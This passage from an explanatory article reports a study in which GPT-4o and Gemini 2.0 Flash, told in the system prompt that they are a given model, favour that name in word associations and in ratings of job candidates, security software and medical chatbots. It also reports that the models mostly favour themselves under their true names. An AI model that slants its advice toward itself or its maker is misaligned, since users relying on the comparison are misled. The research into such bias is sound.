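| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini and Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% | 2.9 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. In psychology, a d of 0.8 counts as large, but values like 6.3 partly reflect how little a model's answers vary from one query to the next. The percentages are easier to interpret. When GPT-4o's prompt said it was Gemini, it assigned nearly every good word to Gemini and nearly every bad one to GPT.

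Just mentioning a name did not have this effect. With the line "You are not ChatGPT", GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often favoured the other name even more. The switch also worked with Kingo, a model the researchers had invented, so it doesn't depend on favourable training text about a particular brand. When pronouns replaced the names, both models linked "me" with the good words even without a system prompt. The name seems to determine which model this existing preference for "me" is applied to.

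The researchers argue that this isn't role-play, because asking the models to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the effect. But that result doesn't rule out role-play, since a model playing ChatGPT could stay in the role while trying to be fair. If Marks and colleagues are right, an assistant's ordinary identity is a role too. Whether or not the model is role-playing, the name changes its answers.

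The assigned name also changed judgements of more practical importance, though by less. The researchers asked the two models to rate job candidates who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, and to rate security software and medical chatbots built on one model or the other. GPT-4o's largest single shift was in its safety ratings for medical chatbots. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave a GPT-based chatbot 4.77 out of 7 and a Gemini-based one 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 4.57 and 5.11. Most differences were under a quarter of a point. Across all the tests, the ratings favoured the option linked to the assigned name 65.6 percent of the time. Gemini was less consistent than GPT-4o, and under its true name it rated a Claude-based medical chatbot as slightly safer than a Gemini-based one.

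These results suggest that a false name can bias a model's advice. If a company asks Kimi K2.5 to compare AI suppliers, and the model takes itself to be Claude, its advice may lean towards Anthropic's products even if nobody intended it. The study assigned false names in the system prompt, so it doesn't show that a false name learned in training has the same effect, but the models already linked "me" with good words before any prompt supplied a name. Correcting the name wouldn't make the advice neutral, because models told their true names mostly favoured themselves.
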